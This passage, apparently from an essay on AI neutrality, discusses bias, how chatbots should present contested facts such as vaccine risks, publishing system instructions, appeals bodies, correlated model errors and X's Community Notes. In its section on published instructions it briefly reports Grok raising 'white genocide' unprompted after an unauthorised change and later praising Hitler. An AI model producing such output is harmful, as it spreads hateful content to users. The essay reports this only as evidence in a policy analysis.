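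Smith (2026) argues in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* that treating AI as naturally neutral is itself an ideology, because it makes any attempt to correct bias look like interference with the truth. She cites an algorithm in US hospitals that assigned Black patients half as much care as equally sick white patients. The algorithm predicted what patients would cost, and hospitals used the prediction as a measure of how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so this measure made them look healthier without anyone having to insert a political opinion.

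So some standard always applies, but that doesn't mean all standards are equally good or that one authority should choose. When someone throws a rock from a canoe into a pond, the water level falls. A standard that treats this as true is better than one that treats it as false, no matter who trained the model.

### One question, three kinds of answer

McKenna predicts that even if everyone agreed that AI may persuade people only of truths, they would still fight over what is true. McKenna's example is a new vaccine that regulators have approved and health officials promote with chatbots. Anyone who doubts the vaccine will also object to the chatbots.

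Suppose parents ask such a chatbot whether healthy 16-year-old boys should have the vaccine. In this invented case, it prevents 20 hospital admissions per 100,000 boys. Everyone who has studied the data, including the manufacturer, accepts that the vaccine sometimes causes inflammation of the heart, but some studies find 5 cases per 100,000 boys and others 25.

If a case of inflammation is as bad as a hospital admission, then at the lower rate the vaccine prevents 15 more serious illnesses than it causes, and at the higher rate it causes 5 more than it prevents. Whether the two are equally bad and whether schools should require the vaccine are both questions of values.

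A chatbot told to say either that the vaccine is safe or that it is dangerous would hide all of this. A chatbot could instead say that the vaccine can cause heart inflammation, give both rates, explain why the studies differ, and help parents work out which risks matter most to them. Sceptics and supporters could both accept this answer without agreeing on what to do.

Developers have begun to test how evenly models treat contested political questions. In November 2025 Anthropic gave several models 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for opposite positions, and rated how evenly they treated each pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Claude did the grading, which is a reason for caution. A high score is desirable only when neither side has the facts wrong. A model that argued equally well that the vaccine can and can't cause heart inflammation would score well,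 but one of its two answers would mislead people.

This design's weakness is that somebody has to sort claims into settled, disputed and evaluative. Tobacco companies spent decades making a settled fact look disputed. Facebook did the opposite when it treated the origin of a virus as settled. People therefore need a way to challenge how claims are sorted.

### Publishing standards and hearing appeals

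The developer could publish a rule that the chatbot gives the risk of side effects separately by age and sex, and explain that an average over all adults would hide the risk to teenage boys. A cardiologist or a sceptical parent could then criticise the rule itself. Longino's condition of shared public standards requires much the same thing.

Grok provides some evidence on whether publishing an AI system's instructions helps. xAI began publishing Grok's standing instructions in May 2025, after an unauthorised change made it bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. When Grok praised Hitler that July, outsiders could point to a new line in the instructions, which was not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line, but later blamed outdated code that an update had reactivated for 16 hours. Publication helped people ask the right questions,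 but the line they found may not have been the main cause.

An appeal procedure would let the cardiologist report that the chatbot had quoted the rate for all adults. The Pentagon's guidance gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a disputed answer. GSA's clause could make such complaints easier to prove, because it requires a system that records its retrieval and reasoning steps to show users a summary of them. But these procedures serve the government as a customer, and the department that complains also enforces the contract. For the vaccine chatbot, someone independent of the developer and the complainant should decide the appeal. The developer should also notify parents who received the wrong rate, since correcting later answers doesn't help them.

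An independent appeals body can overturn a company's decisions. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, issued 20 rulings in 2021 and overturned Meta in 14. It chose those cases from more than a million appeals, so the figures don't measure how often Meta was wrong, and nearly everyone who appealed got no ruling.

### Asking more than one system

Parents could ask several chatbots the same question. If three systems are each right 90% of the time, the majority will be right about 97% of the time, but only if their mistakes are independent.

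Real systems often make the same mistakes. In a 2025 study of correlated errors, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. Agreement between chatbots is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, especially if they all found the same study of the vaccine, though disagreement is still a useful warning.

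### Notes that opponents both accept

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, lets ordinary users correct posts. Anyone who joins can propose a note or rate other people's, and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The software works out who usually disagrees from past ratings. In simplified form, it assumes that

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

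The last term accounts for support that people give a note because it suits their side. The remainder is the note's helpfulness, which usually has to reach about 0.40 before X shows the note.

Suppose 80% of raters support the vaccine and 20% are sceptics. A note calling sceptics ignorant gets approval from 90% of supporters and 10% of sceptics, while a note giving the correct rate for boys gets approval from 70% of each group. The insulting note wins on total approval, 74% to 70%. If the two groups are weighted equally, the insulting note's approval falls to 50% and the informative note's stays at 70%.

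The notes that X shows tend to be accurate. In 2024 Matthew Allen and colleagues checked 205 of them about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5% entirely accurate. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that reposts fell by 46% once a note appeared, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life, because much of the sharing had happened before the note was added.

Many accurate notes never appear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group critical of X, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which somebody had proposed an accurate note. In 74% of cases, X hadn't shown the note to all users. The design makes this predictable, because sceptics who reject every trial will vote down even a correct note about what the trials found. The design will also approve a mistaken note if both sides share the mistake.

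Applying this to chatbots is harder because their conversations are private, so nobody else can rate an answer. A developer could instead ask people with opposing views to review its standard answers to common questions, such as the one about the vaccine. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tried something similar in 2025, asking about 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left, and telling models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. But the raters judged slant rather than accuracy, and an accurate answer can seem slanted when the facts support one side.
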